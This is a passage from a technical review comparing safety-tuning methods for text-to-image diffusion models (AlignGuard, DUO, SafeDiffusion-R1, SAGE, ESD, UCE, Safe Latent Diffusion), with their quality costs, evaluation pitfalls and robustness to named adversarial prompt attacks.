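In He and colleagues' GenEval experiment, the model tuned with a KL penalty scored 10.17 on HPSv3, against 6.91 without the penalty and 9.70 for the untuned model. Liang and colleagues conclude that the penalty only slows gaming, because runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps, when the penalized model had reached a GenEval score of only 0.81, against 0.94 without the penalty.

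GARDO, the paper's own method, applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images, those that the training judge rates much higher than two other judges do. An image that beats 90% of its batch on the training score but only 30% and 40% on the others (35% on average) has a disagreement of $0.90-0.35=0.55$. GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with an HPSv3 of 9.27, so it avoided most of the damage while keeping the trained score high. It also rewards variety, and its images were more varied than the untuned model's.

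He and colleagues tested object composition and text rendering, not safety. In safety tuning, penalizing only the images that judges disagree on might also weaken the pull back towards a harmful reference model, as long as the judges don't all miss the same harm.

#### Human checks

People can recognize both hidden harm and ruined pictures, but they do not always agree on what is harmful. Qu and colleagues' three annotators reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.47), while the two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached 0.786. Labelling therefore requires clear criteria and more than one annotator per image. Labelling 400 randomly chosen images is enough to estimate an unsafe rate of 8% to within about three percentage points.

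## What safety tuning costs in image quality and prompt following

Most requests to an image generator are harmless, so developers need to know whether safety tuning makes ordinary pictures worse. The table shows the FID (lower is better) and CLIPScore (higher is better) that Park and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues published for their own systems, measured on COCO captions before and after tuning.

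| System | Generator | COCO captions | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO, nudity, $\beta=500$ | SD 1.4 | 30,000 | 13.52 → 13.65 | 30.95 → 19.88 |
| DUO, nudity, $\beta=250$ | SD 1.4 | 30,000 | 13.52 → 13.59 | 30.95 → 30.84 |
| AlignGuard | SD 1.5 | 3,000 | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| AlignGuard | SD 2.1 | 3,000 | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| AlignGuard | SDXL | 3,000 | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |
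| SafeDiffusion-R1 | SD 1.4 | about 3,000 | 37.35 → 52.28 | 31.3 → 31.1 |

DUO's CLIPScore of 19.88 is almost certainly a misprint. When Liu and colleagues trained ESD to erase all 723 of AlignGuard's concepts, the training ruined the generator, which scored 19.01 with an FID of 117. A model that matched its prompts so poorly is very unlikely to have DUO's FID of 13.65. At $\beta=250$, which lets the model change more, DUO scored 30.84, so its true score at $\beta=500$ probably lies between that and the untuned model's 30.95.

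With that correction, DUO's nudity version barely worsens the results on these tests, and AlignGuard lowers CLIPScore by about one point on each generator. SafeDiffusion-R1 keeps its CLIPScore, but its FID rises by 15.

### Why FID values depend on the test

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are nearly the same generator, yet their untuned FIDs in the table range from 13.52 to 69.77. FID describes each image by 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network. It then summarizes a whole set of images by the average $m$ of those numbers and their covariance $C$, which records how they vary together:

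$$\text{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

If each image were described by a single number, and the two sets of images had means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, FID would be $(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$. A generator with the right average but too little variety would still get a positive FID.

FID also depends on the number of images. Two sets of $n$ images from the same source have slightly different averages by chance, and the expected squared difference is $2s^2/n$ for each of the 2,048 features, where $s^2$ is the feature's variance. The covariance has about 2.1 million separate entries, too many to estimate accurately from 3,000 images. A perfect generator would therefore get a clearly positive FID on 3,000 captions and a much lower one on 30,000.

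The number of images does not fully explain the differences in FID, because Liu's and Kumar's tests are about the same size and their FIDs still differ by more than 30. Kumar and colleagues also report two FIDs for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, 37.35 here and 90.91 in their comparison of rewards. The choice of real images and the way the software resizes them probably matter too.

Percentage changes in FID are misleading for the same reason. AlignGuard's rise of 1.19 is under 2% of 69.77, but much of the 69.77 may be the floor, which tuning cannot change. The absolute rise is a better guide, though it still depends on the test. It is also small compared with the differences between AlignGuard's own settings, since one variant of the tuned model has a better FID than the untuned generator.

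### The price of a lower unsafe rate

Liu and colleagues published enough variants of AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to show how quality changes with safety. This table gives unsafe rates on CoProV2's test prompts and the other two scores on COCO captions.

| Variant | Unsafe rate | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Seven adapters averaged (Model Soups) | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
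| Co-Merge with 10 prompts | 0.08 | 70.73 | 33.35 |
| Adapter rank 2 | 0.08 | 68.68 | 32.87 |
| Default (rank 4, 100 prompts) | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Adapter rank 8 | 0.03 | 73.42 | 31.91 |
| Adapter rank 16 | 0.03 | 77.67 | 30.99 |

Most of the safety gain comes with little loss in image quality or prompt following. Averaging the adapters removes almost three quarters of the flagged images and lowers CLIPScore by 0.12. The last few points of safety gain come with much larger losses. Going from rank 8 to rank 16 raises FID by over 4 and leaves the unsafe rate unchanged.

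AlignGuard's default of 100 prompts to guide the merging does not look like the best choice. With 10 prompts, CLIPScore is one point higher, and the unsafe rate differs by 0.01, which is well within the error of the classifiers. One point is nearly the entire CLIPScore drop in AlignGuard's main results.

### SafeDiffusion-R1: one score rises, another gets worse

SafeDiffusion-R1 scored higher than the generator it started from on GenEval, a test with 553 prompts. Kumar and colleagues made four images for each prompt and scored two models, one trained on both nudity and compositional prompts and one trained on nudity prompts alone. The table gives the percentage of correct images.

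| Task | Untuned | Nudity prompts only | Nudity and compositional prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Two objects | 39.7 | 43.9 | 61.4 |
| Counting | 31.6 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Colour | 74.7 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| Position | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Colours on the right objects | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 42.08 | 44.12 | 47.83 |

Almost two thirds of the gain in the last column comes from prompts with two objects, and without them it shrinks from 5.75 points to 2.04. The compositional training prompts were modelled on GenEval, so the model was trained on the kind of request the test scores. The smaller gain may also be partly due to chance, which can shift a task's score by two or three points because each task has only roughly 370 images.

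The run on AlignGuard's prompts, apparently without the GenEval-style ones, reached 48.8%, which suggests that the reward matters as well as the prompts. On harmless prompts the reward is HPSv2's score for how well the image suits the prompt, so training on many of them should improve prompt following regardless of the harmful ones. As with T2I-SPO, the comparison includes no model trained on the harmless prompts alone, so it is unknown how much the safety part reduces image quality or prompt following.

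FID, however, got worse. Kumar and colleagues mainly blame the training images, which the generator made itself and which differ from COCO's photographs. This explanation is weak, because DUO and AlignGuard also train only on generated images, and their FIDs on the Stable Diffusion 1 models rose by only about 0.1 and 1.2. The reward, HPSv2, is a more likely cause. It favours the look that people preferred in earlier comparisons, and Hong and colleagues found that a generator trained on a score from the same family drifted towards oversaturated colours. This would make the images look less like ordinary photographs but hardly affect whether they contain the right objects.

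Kumar and colleagues also argue that FID measures a shift in the overall set of images, not how good each one looks. That is fair, since a glossier style could raise FID without bothering anyone. But they go too far in suggesting that rival methods often get low FIDs by losing variety. Losing variety makes the covariance of the generated images smaller than that of the real images, which raises FID by the formula above. Their own table is consistent with this, as EraseDiff, an erasure method whose output they describe as distorted, has an FID of 307.70.

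### What CLIPScore hides

SafeDiffusion-R1's CLIPScore hardly changed while its GenEval average rose by almost six points. Yousaf and colleagues, in their 2026 study of lost structure in text encoders, looked for the opposite case, in which a model keeps a good CLIPScore but gets worse at following prompts. They measured prompt following with TIFA, which has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about them. The generator makes one image per prompt, and the score is the percentage of questions that a vision-language model answers correctly from the images. For a prompt describing a small blue book on a large red one, the questions might be whether there are two books and what colour the larger one is. Random guessing would score about 42% if the multiple-choice questions have four options, so a score near 60% is only about 18 points above chance.

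The table shows some of their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the percentage of test prompts, most of them adversarial, that still produced nudity.

| Method | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
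| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |

DES, the text-encoder method that SAGE builds on, has a better FID than the untuned model, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower. FID doesn't take the prompt into account, so it cannot detect an image that doesn't match the prompt.

Yousaf and colleagues overstate the case against CLIPScore. CLIPScore and TIFA rank all ten models in their comparison in the same order, except that DES and Safe Latent Diffusion tie on CLIPScore. The main problem is that losses look smaller in CLIPScore, where one point corresponds to between 2.4 and 5.1 points of TIFA. A fall in CLIPScore from 26.5 to 25.5 looks negligible but can mean that one more TIFA question in twenty gets the wrong answer.

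CLIPScore doesn't show which aspects of prompt following safety tuning damages most. DES loses 13 points on TIFA's food questions and about one point on its spatial relation questions, but its CLIPScore is close to 0.30 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) in every category. CLIP is known to be poor at counting and at linking attributes to objects, so if a user asks for three dogs, a picture of two can score about as well as a picture of three.

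### How matching prompts one by one loses their relations

Most text-encoder methods protect harmless prompts much as Safe-CLIP does, by keeping each one's embedding close to its old position. With $T_0$ for the original encoder, $T_\theta$ for the tuned one and $B$ harmless prompts $p_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}=1-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),T_0(p_i)\big)$$

Each term involves a single prompt, so nothing in the loss keeps two prompts the right distance apart. For example, suppose embeddings are directions on a circle, and tuning turns each one by 9 degrees (an invented number), some clockwise and some counterclockwise. The angle between two embeddings that turn opposite ways would then change.

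| Prompt | Before | After | Angle to the first prompt, before | Angle to the first prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three golden retrievers | 0° | 9° | – | – |
| Three dogs | 10° | 1° | 10° | 8° |
| Two golden retrievers | 16° | 25° | 16° | 16° |
| A cat | 30° | 21° | 30° | 12° |

The cosine of 9 degrees is 0.988, so the loss is only 0.012. But the embedding of the cat prompt is now closer to that of the three golden retrievers than the embedding of the two golden retrievers is. The denoiser learned to generate images from the old arrangement of embeddings, so it may get the details of such a prompt wrong even when the picture matches the prompt overall.

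Yousaf and colleagues call this semantic collapse and measure it in two ways. The first is the spread $S$, the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. In the example, $S$ falls from 0.035 to 0.027, a ratio of 0.77. The ratio is 0.80 for DES and about 0.71 for AdvUnlearn. The second measure is the overlap between each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after tuning, which is the number of prompts the two lists share divided by the number of different prompts in them. DES scores 0.52, equivalent to keeping between three and four of the five.

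Within DES, the categories of prompts whose embeddings contracted most also lost the most TIFA points (a correlation of −0.86). This suggests that contraction may weaken prompt following, but TIFA has only 11 categories, and something else about food prompts could cause both the contraction and the lower scores. A better test is to preserve the structure of the embeddings during tuning and see whether prompt following recovers.

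### What SAGE preserves

SAGE (structure-aware geometric regularization) adds two terms to DES's training loss. One, $\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)$, penalizes the tuned encoder only when the spread of its embeddings, $S_\theta$, falls below the original encoder's, $S_0$. A version that also penalized increases in spread let through about twice as many attacks.

The other term is 1 minus the correlation between the old and new similarities of each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours under the original encoder. In the example, the similarities of the three other prompts to the first were 0.985, 0.961 and 0.866, and became 0.990, 0.961 and 0.978. Their correlation is about 0.09, so this loss would be 0.91, compared with 0.012 for the one-by-one loss. Correlation ignores overall scale, so this term would not change if all the prompts moved closer together in proportion, but the spread term covers that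 case.

Preserving the original structure is risky because it also preserves how close the embeddings of ordinary prompts are to nudity. SAGE therefore adds the embedding of the word "nudity" to every tuned embedding before it computes the new similarities. Without this step, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time instead of 1.1%.

The result is a TIFA score of 75.4, compared with 71.6 for DES. Yousaf and colleagues call this a 5.0% gain, which is the 3.8-point difference divided by the untuned model's score of 76.3.

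| Terms added to DES | TIFA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 1.0 |
| Spread | 74.5 | 1.1 |
| Neighbours | 76.0 | 1.7 |
| Both | 75.4 | 1.2 |

The neighbour term alone reverses nearly all of DES's decline. Adding the spread term lowers TIFA slightly and makes the model a little safer. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, the neighbour term's effect is good evidence that lost relations between prompts caused most of the decline.

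The reported attack success rates may be slightly too low. When Yousaf and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 5 to 100, attack success ranged from 1.1% to 4.1% with no clear pattern, and they chose the best number using a sample of the prompts on which they later reported results. Long prompts also remain harder. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o scored the untuned model 56.1, SAGE 53.0 and DES 44.5.

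The main SAGE model removes only sexual content. When Yousaf and colleagues added training pairs for violence and illegal activity, CLIPScore fell to 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the untuned model. They give no TIFA score for that version, but if the two scores fell in the same proportion as in their other results, the 1.6-point drop in CLIPScore would correspond to a drop of roughly four to eight points in TIFA.

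### AlignGuard on TIFA

AlignGuard is the only preference-tuned system in the study. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lowers the TIFA prompt-following score from 79.1 to 75.9, and SAGE lowers it to 75.7. AlignGuard lets through 36.5% of the attacks and SAGE 12.2%, but all the attacks aim at sexual content, the only kind of harm SAGE was tuned to remove, while AlignGuard covers seven kinds.

AlignGuard's scores fall most on questions about activities (72.3 to 66.9) and materials (87.6 to 83.3), while counting improves slightly. The drop on activities may come from its training pairs, which replace people doing something harmful with a pleasant scene, so the model may have learned to draw less action in general. Semantic collapse cannot be the cause, because AlignGuard does not change the text encoder. For the same reason, SAGE's terms do not apply to AlignGuard, DUO or SafeDiffusion-R1.

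### Harmless requests close to the harmful ones

Nine of the twelve earlier safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues list were tested for ordinary quality on COCO, whose captions describe subjects such as kitchens, buses and dogs that have little in common with what safety tuning targets. Tuning is more likely to damage requests that share features with the harmful images, such as an anatomical drawing, a classical nude, a surgical scene or a news photograph of a war. DUO seems likely to cause this damage because it removes visual features whatever the prompt says. Park and colleagues checked foods that resemble blood, but none of the scores above covers medical, artistic or news images.

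A test could generate pictures from a few hundred such prompts with both the original and tuned models, then ask TIFA-style questions about them. Developers would first have to decide which answers they want. A clothed Venus would be a success for a developer who wants no nudity at all but a failure for a museum.

The scores are also a poor measure of who appears in the pictures. Liu and colleagues measured variety with LPIPS on 2,100 pairs of outputs. The average difference stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL. LPIPS would detect a model that repeats one composition, but not one that draws fewer women or old people. Schramowski and colleagues found that untuned Stable Diffusion produced nudity far more often for some nationalities than for others, so training against nudity could change pictures of those groups more than others.

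Human ratings could settle whether SafeDiffusion-R1's higher FID reflects worse pictures or only a different style, but Kumar and colleagues offer selected examples instead. Yousaf and colleagues list twelve methods, and only Safe Latent Diffusion has an entry for a human study of ordinary image quality.

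## Preference tuning against concept erasure and inference-time guidance

Concept erasure and inference-time guidance can make a generator safer without preference pairs. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a named concept. Inference-time guidance leaves the weights unchanged and corrects each image during generation. Papers on preference tuning usually claim that it beats both, but the ranking depends heavily on which harms the test covers and which classifier is used to detect them.

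### Erasure by training: ESD

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the name of the unwanted concept. A frozen copy of the generator supplies the training target. In the form that Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, give for this family of methods, the target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\big)$$

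where $c$ is the concept's name and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. Suppose the frozen model's estimate for one value is 0.10 without a prompt and 0.30 with the concept's name. At $\eta=0$ the target is 0.10, so the model learns to ignore the word. At $\eta=1$ the target is −0.10, so the model moves as far away from the concept as it used to move towards it.

ESD-x, one version of ESD, trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits broad concepts such as nudity, which a model can draw even when the prompt doesn't name them. Both versions produce a model that runs as fast as the original.

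When Chen and colleagues raised $\eta$, attacks on the erased model succeeded less often, but FID rose sharply once $\eta$ passed 1. They attribute the rise in FID to the lack of a positive example. The loss pushes the model away from a concept without showing it what to draw instead, which can leave washed-out or incoherent areas. In preference tuning, the safe counterpart serves as the positive example.

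AdvUnlearn's adversarial training repeatedly searches for wordings that bring the erased concept back and teaches the model to withstand them.

### Erasure by calculation: UCE

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes only the cross-attention matrices that convert the encoded prompt into a form the image layers can use. Let $W$ be one of the original matrices, $e_i$ the encoded concepts to erase, $n_i$ the neutral text that should replace each one, and $k_j$ the prompts to protect. UCE looks for the new matrix $W'$ that minimizes

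$$\sum_i\|W'e_i-Wn_i\|^2+\sum_j\|W'k_j-Wk_j\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so UCE needs no training loop and no images.

The weakness is that every prompt shares the same matrix, so an edit meant for some prompts can change the output for others. Suppose one row of $W$ is (1.0, 0.5). The concept to erase, (1, 0), gives 1.0 and should give 0.2. The prompt to protect, (0.8, 0.6), gives 1.1 and should stay there. The row that meets both requirements is about (0.2, 1.57). This new row also raises the output for a third prompt, (0, 1), from 0.5 to 1.57, although that prompt was not selected for erasure or protection.

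### Guidance: Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion needs only a written list of unsafe concepts, $c_S$. At each denoising step it subtracts part of that list's influence from the prompt's influence. Without some refinements, the calculation is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+7.5\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\mu\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t))\big]$$

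The program sets $\mu$, between 0 and 1, separately for each value, so that it corrects only the values that the prompt seems to push towards the unsafe concepts. If the estimate is 0.10 without a prompt, 0.40 with the prompt and 0.30 with the unsafe list, ordinary guidance gives 2.35 and a full correction ($\mu = 1$) gives 0.85.

The denoiser now runs three times per step instead of two. This can add negligible time because a graphics card can process the three runs together. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured about 2.5 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5 both with and without the third run.

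Safe Latent Diffusion has four strength settings. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on I2P's sexual prompts, the weak setting removed 12.1% of detected nudity, medium 44.7%, strong 71.1% and maximum 82.6%. A paper that reports that its method outperforms Safe Latent Diffusion may have outperformed only one of these settings.

### Two comparisons that disagree

The table shows one comparison from Liu and colleagues and two from Kumar and colleagues, all on I2P prompts. The first column is the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged. The second is the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, and the third is the number that were breasts, genitals or buttocks. The last is the percentage of images that Q16 flagged, averaged over the five categories of harm for which Kumar and colleagues report an AlignGuard figure.

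| Method | Unsafe rate, Liu | Body parts, Kumar | Explicit parts, Kumar | Q16 rate, Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.36 | 646 | 304 | 46.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.19 | 212 | 72 | 31.7 |
| ESD-u | 0.25 | 121 | 33 | 30.9 |
| UCE | 0.30 | 182 | 62 | 29.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 23 | 2 | – |
| AlignGuard | 0.11 | 425 | 136 | 27.9 |

AlignGuard is the safest method in the first and last columns and the least safe in the two nudity columns.

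#### Broad harm or nudity alone

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the methods were trained to avoid. The usual nudity versions of ESD and AdvUnlearn target only nudity, while AlignGuard's adapter covers 723 concepts in seven categories. Liu and colleagues ran CoProV2's broader prompts through a public ESD-u model trained against nudity, and its unsafe rate was 0.48, only slightly below the untuned generator's 0.51.

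Ruan and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran every method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The erasure methods ESD and UCE had about half AlignGuard's unsafe rate on I2P's sexual prompts but more than one and a half times its rate over all seven categories.

#### Different base models

In Kumar and colleagues' nudity count, AlignGuard runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the untuned baseline is version 1.4. They give no count for untuned 2.1, so readers can't tell how much nudity AlignGuard removed.

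The change of generator should have helped AlignGuard, though. Zhang and colleagues found 47.5% less nudity from plain Stable Diffusion 2.1 than from version 1.4 on I2P's sexual prompts. Applying that reduction to Kumar and colleagues' 646 detections gives about 340 for the untuned 2.1 model, fewer than the 425 they found after safety tuning. AlignGuard probably did not increase nudity, since Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the I2P unsafe rate from 0.35 to 0.12 on this generator. More likely, Zhang's and Kumar's counts are not comparable, which is a reason to treat the 425 with caution.

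#### Detectors that contradict each other

Feet, bellies and armpits make up 289 of AlignGuard's 425 detections. Without them, AlignGuard still has about four times as many detections as ESD-u, so the broad definition of exposure explains only part of the gap.

The choice of detector matters more. On I2P's sexual prompts, Kumar and colleagues report that Q16 flagged 20.7% of AlignGuard's images, 35.0% of ESD-u's and 52.4% of Safe Latent Diffusion's. AlignGuard is the best of the three by Q16 but the worst by NudeNet's counts. Q16 detects nudity poorly. Peng and colleagues found that it classified only 45% of images correctly on a test set of explicit pictures, which is worse than guessing.

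Peng and colleagues' comparison also gives conflicting results on whether UCE makes images safer. On 331 of I2P's hardest prompts, Q16 flagged 80% of UCE's images and 43% of the untuned model's, while a vote among four vision-language models flagged 25% and 31%. UCE's images also matched their prompts poorly, with a CLIPScore of 20.6 against 27.3, so Q16 may have been flagging damaged images rather than unsafe ones.

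#### Seven names or 723 concepts

Liu and colleagues first gave every method the full list of 723 concepts, and the two erasure methods collapsed. For the main comparison, they gave the baselines only the names of the seven categories. The table shows results for both setups on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Concepts supplied | Unsafe rate, I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7 | 0.19 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
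| Safe Latent Diffusion | 723 | 0.20 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 7 | 0.25 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD-u | 723 | 0.18 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 | 0.30 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE | 723 | 0.25 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 723 | 0.11 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

A CLIPScore of 3 means that UCE's images were no longer related to their prompts. The toy example suggests that UCE had too few free weights left to protect anything else. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each row of the edited matrices has 768 weights, and erasing 723 concepts puts nearly that many constraints on them.

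Liu and colleagues consider the seven-name version the fairest test because the baselines still work, but it also puts them at a disadvantage. Harassment can look like almost anything, so the word gives an erasure method little to act on, whereas AlignGuard trained on thousands of pictures. A few dozen concrete words would have been a better test, though UCE already produced poor images when Peng and colleagues gave it 20 names.

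The comparison also used Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength. With its strongest setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of about 9% on I2P, and Poppi and colleagues measured 13.5%. AlignGuard's 11% lies between these figures, so guidance at full strength may be about as safe on these prompts, with a greater loss of quality on ordinary ones.

#### An average that cannot be right

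Kumar and colleagues report an overall Q16 rate of 19.82% for AlignGuard, which is lower than all five of the category rates they list. It cannot be an equally weighted average of all seven categories, because the seven rates would then add up to 138.74, and the five listed already add up to 139.35.

The first table therefore uses the average of the five listed categories. AlignGuard's average is still lower than those of the other three methods, but by 2 to 4 points instead of the 11 to 14 points given by the printed average. Safe Latent Diffusion has a lower rate than AlignGuard in four of the five categories, sometimes only slightly, and a higher rate only on sexual prompts, where Q16 is least reliable.

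### Choosing between them

Erasure has worked better for removing one well-defined kind of content. AdvUnlearn left two explicit detections in Kumar and colleagues' test, but it lowered prompt following on TIFA by 13 points in Yousaf and colleagues' study. A developer would have to weigh that loss against the nudity that a gentler method leaves.

AlignGuard has the best evidence of the methods compared here for handling many kinds of harm at once. Guidance accepts a list of any length without damage, but Liu and colleagues got no extra safety from a longer list. One reason may be that Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it would cut off most of a 723-item list passed to it as a single text.

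Erasure and guidance have an advantage where developers cannot make the training images. Preference tuning needs a rejected picture of each kind of harm, and for some material, such as sexual images of children, creating one is illegal in most countries. Erasure and guidance can work from words, so developers do not have to produce a collection of harmful pictures. When developers can make image pairs, preference tuning is more precise, because the pairs can show exactly which features to remove, while a word like "nudity" covers a marble statue as well as a pornographic photograph.

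Guidance is the easiest to adjust because a company can change the list of concepts or the strength for each request. A medical publisher and a children's app could therefore use the same weights, whereas erasure and merged preference adapters fix one policy for everybody. This advantage disappears when the weights are public, since anyone can leave out the guidance code. For a hosted model, Liu and colleagues recommend combining AlignGuard with a separate safeguard such as the Latent Guard prompt filter. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) presents a newer guidance method as one layer of defence among several.

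### Hybrids

#### Erasure with a positive example

Chen and colleagues' Bi-Erasing trains the denoiser on an unsafe image and a safe one together. Image features take the place of the concept's name. With $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}^-$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}^+$ for the frozen model's estimates under the features of the unsafe and safe images, and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for its estimate without either, the two targets are

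$$\epsilon_{\text{ref}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}^--\epsilon_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\epsilon_{\text{ref}}^++\omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}^+-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

The first is ESD's target, and the second pulls the model towards the safe image with strength $\omega$. Before this, a mask covers the background of both images so that the model learns mainly from the relevant people or objects.

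Like Bi-Erasing, Diffusion-DPO trains the model toward one kind of output and away from another, but Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the error on the rejected image grows. Bi-Erasing's loss is lowest when the model matches its two targets, so moving past them does not lower the loss.

In a preliminary test on nudity, Chen and colleagues compared the two directions separately and together.

| Training | Attack success | CLIPScore | FID |
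|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0.91 | 29.31 | 14.75 |
| Safe images only | 0.86 | 29.19 | 16.24 |
| Unsafe images only | 0.48 | 27.47 | 15.87 |
| Both | 0.57 | 28.20 | 15.48 |

In this test, tuning on safe images alone barely helps. Tuning on both safe and unsafe images gives better quality and prompt following than tuning on unsafe images alone, but more attacks succeed.

#### Correcting one image at a time

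Peng and colleagues' prompt-noise optimization needs no training and changes no weights. It generates an image and uses the Q16 classifier to estimate the probability that the image is safe. If that probability is below 50%, it backpropagates the score through all 50 denoising steps, adjusts both the encoded prompt and the random noise, and tries again, up to 25 times.

Adjusting both the prompt and the noise works better than adjusting either alone. Adjusting only the prompt cut the share of images Q16 classified as unsafe to 3% but lowered CLIPScore to 20.8. Adjusting only the noise kept CLIPScore at 26.7 but left 20% of images unsafe, because noise mostly affects an image's details rather than its subject. Adjusting both cut the unsafe rate to 1%, with a CLIPScore of 23.9.

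The 1% figure comes from the classifier that the method optimizes against. The vision-language models flagged 5% of the method's images, compared with 7% for Safe Latent Diffusion when Peng and colleagues kept the safest of ten images per prompt. That is a difference of about seven images across 331 prompts, and both approaches take roughly 25 seconds per prompt. The advantage was clearer on 50 adversarial prompts about violence, with 8% flagged for the method and 32% for Safe Latent Diffusion. The comparison includes no preference-tuned model.

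The method also needs more memory, about 13 gigabytes instead of 8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An image that passes the first check needs no extra processing, so most users of a hosted service would not notice the method.

#### Preference tuning with a setting for each user

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give preference tuning some of the flexibility of inference-time guidance. They train an adapter with the Diffusion-DPO loss and feed it a description of the user as well as the prompt. Their dataset has 44,100 pairs and 1,000 simulated users. A language model inferred each user's tolerance for each kind of content from attributes such as age, religion and health. For a harmful prompt, the safe image is preferred if the user's profile bans that content, and the harmful image is preferred if the profile allows it.

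The adapter adds about 6% to the time per image, and each user's profile takes 16 kilobytes. Lei and colleagues report stronger suppression than fixed methods under strict profiles and better image quality under permissive ones. But the method also trains a model to draw harmful content on request, so anyone who obtains the adapter can choose the most permissive profile.

### Independent tests and newer generators

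Every comparison in this section comes from a group promoting its own method. The closest to an outside check on AlignGuard comes from Ruan and colleagues and Poppi and colleagues, who both presented rival methods but still found that AlignGuard performed much better than UCE on the full I2P set. EraseBench, a benchmark that *Concept Removal Guidance* cites, examines the side effects of concept erasure, which is only one of the families of methods compared here.

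The comparisons also use Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux process text and image together in shared attention layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention matrices that UCE edits and ESD-x trains, and both methods need redesigning for them. Preference tuning needs only the denoiser's prediction errors, and Park and colleagues have applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3. Prompt-noise optimization can also run on Flux, but Peng and colleagues measured peak memory use of about 68 gigabytes, compared with 35 for ordinary generation.

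## Whether trained-in safety lasts

The unsafe rates in the previous sections mostly describe models as their developers left them, on prompts not designed to get past the tuning. Once a model is public, some people search for wordings that defeat the tuning, and others train the model further, either for harmless purposes or to make it draw harmful content again. A model can withstand one of these and fail another. In Yousaf and colleagues' comparison, only 0.4% of attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that trains against adversarial prompts. But *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that measures safety after harmless fine-tuning, shows that AdvUnlearn's model produces harmful images again after further training.

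### Adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against four published attack methods. Each method started from CoProV2's test prompts and produced prompts that look harmless but still lead to harmful images. The table compares the unsafe rates under these attacks with the rates on the plain test prompts.

| Prompts | Untuned | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
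| Plain CoProV2 test prompts | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard removes 81% to 85% of the flagged images under attack, almost as many as the 86% it removes on plain prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tuning works even when the prompt does not name the harm.

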